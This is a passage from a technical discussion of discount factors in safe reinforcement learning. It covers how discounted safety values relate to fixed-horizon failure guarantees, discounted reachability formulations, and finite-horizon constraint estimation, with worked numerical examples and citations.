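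The guarantee is correct, but it requires a failure rate far below $p$. For $T = 100$, the permitted rate is 273 times smaller than $p$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 376,000 times smaller when $\gamma = 0.9$. If we use a plain average over steps 0 to $T$ instead, a failure rate of $p/(T+1)$ is low enough, which is 101 times smaller than $p$ here. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same finite-horizon condition.

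### Discounting as a random end

Discounting can be justified as a way to account for the chance that an episode ends early. Suppose the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, whatever the state. Step $t$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, so the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode of random length. Later rewards are just as important as earlier ones, but they are discounted because the episode is less likely to reach them.

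The same idea applies to safety. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value that equals the probability of no violation before the episode's random end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a discounted safety constraint as an average of the probabilities of staying safe over different horizons, with exponentially decaying weights. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, for tasks that require reaching a target while avoiding obstacles.

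These quantities cover the whole run, so they avoid the problem of adding up separate steps. If a machine actually stops at random, for example because a user may switch it off at any moment, they are what the designer wants to know.

Many machines run for a known time rather than a random one. The disturbed scalar run always crosses a margin of 1 at step 37, so its probability of staying safe over a fixed run of 100 steps is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, only 2% of random episodes last until step 37, so the discounted safety value is 98%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average episode lasts 100 steps, the same as the fixed run, but the value is still 31% because many episodes end before step 37.

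A discounted safety value implies a guarantee for a fixed horizon. A fraction $\gamma^H$ of the random episodes reach step $H$. If a run of $H$ steps fails with probability $F$, then at least $\gamma^H F$ of these episodes contain a failure. So $F$ is at most the discounted probability of failure divided by $\gamma^H$. To guarantee that $F$ is below 1% over 100 steps, the discounted probability must be below 0.37% for $\gamma = 0.99$ and below about 3 in ten million for $\gamma = 0.9$.

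This suggests choosing $\gamma = 1 - 1/H$, which loses only a factor of about 2.7. That choice is reasonable for safety values, but it conflicts with the condition $\gamma L < 1$, which keeps the discounted drift sum finite. With this $\gamma$, the condition requires $L^H$ to be below about 2.7, so an initial gap could not triple over the whole horizon. For the scalar system, $L^{100}$ is about 131. When drift grows quickly, a discount factor small enough to make the sum finite therefore gives almost no weight to the end of the run.

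### Discounting inside a maximum

Discounting does no harm to a safety test that uses only the sign of a number. In Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, the task is to reach a target without breaking a constraint, even under the worst disturbance. A function $\ell$ is negative inside the target, and a function $c$ is negative wherever the constraint holds. For a run that reaches the target at time $t$, they consider

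$$\max\Big\{e^{-at}\,\ell(x(t)),\ \max_{s\le t}\,e^{-as}\,c(x(s))\Big\},$$

where $a$ is a discount rate per second. This is negative exactly when the run is in the target at time $t$ and has satisfied the constraint throughout. Multiplying a number by a positive weight does not change its sign, so the set of states from which the task is possible is the same for every $a > 0$. A late violation cannot disappear among earlier successes, because the formula takes the maximum instead of a sum.

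*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result for deterministic systems in discrete time. The discounted value is $\gamma^N$ if the system arrives safely after $N$ steps, and zero otherwise. A positive value therefore proves that safe arrival is possible, and its size depends only on the number of steps.

In practice, a computer has to approximate these values, which makes their sign harder to determine. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe arrival after 100 steps has the value 0.00003. A network with errors of up to 0.001 cannot distinguish this from zero and can recognise safe arrivals only within 65 steps. A weaker discount keeps the values larger but can make the function harder to approximate. Li and colleagues use Grönwall's inequality to prove that their value function is Lipschitz if $a$ exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. This condition is the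 continuous-time counterpart of $\gamma L < 1$.

Another approach is to discount only the reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises a discounted return subject to an undiscounted limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This keeps the learning objective convenient without weakening the safety requirement. However, when reward and safety are discounted differently, the best policy may need to remember earlier states.

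The learning algorithm must also account for the difference between infinite discounted sums and finite horizons. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, found that a common method for predicting whether the next policy will satisfy its constraint relies on an infinite discounted sum. When the constraint is undiscounted and covers a finite horizon, this prediction can be badly wrong, and the algorithm then chooses policies that violate the constraint. Their method estimates the change in the constraint from gradients along finite runs.
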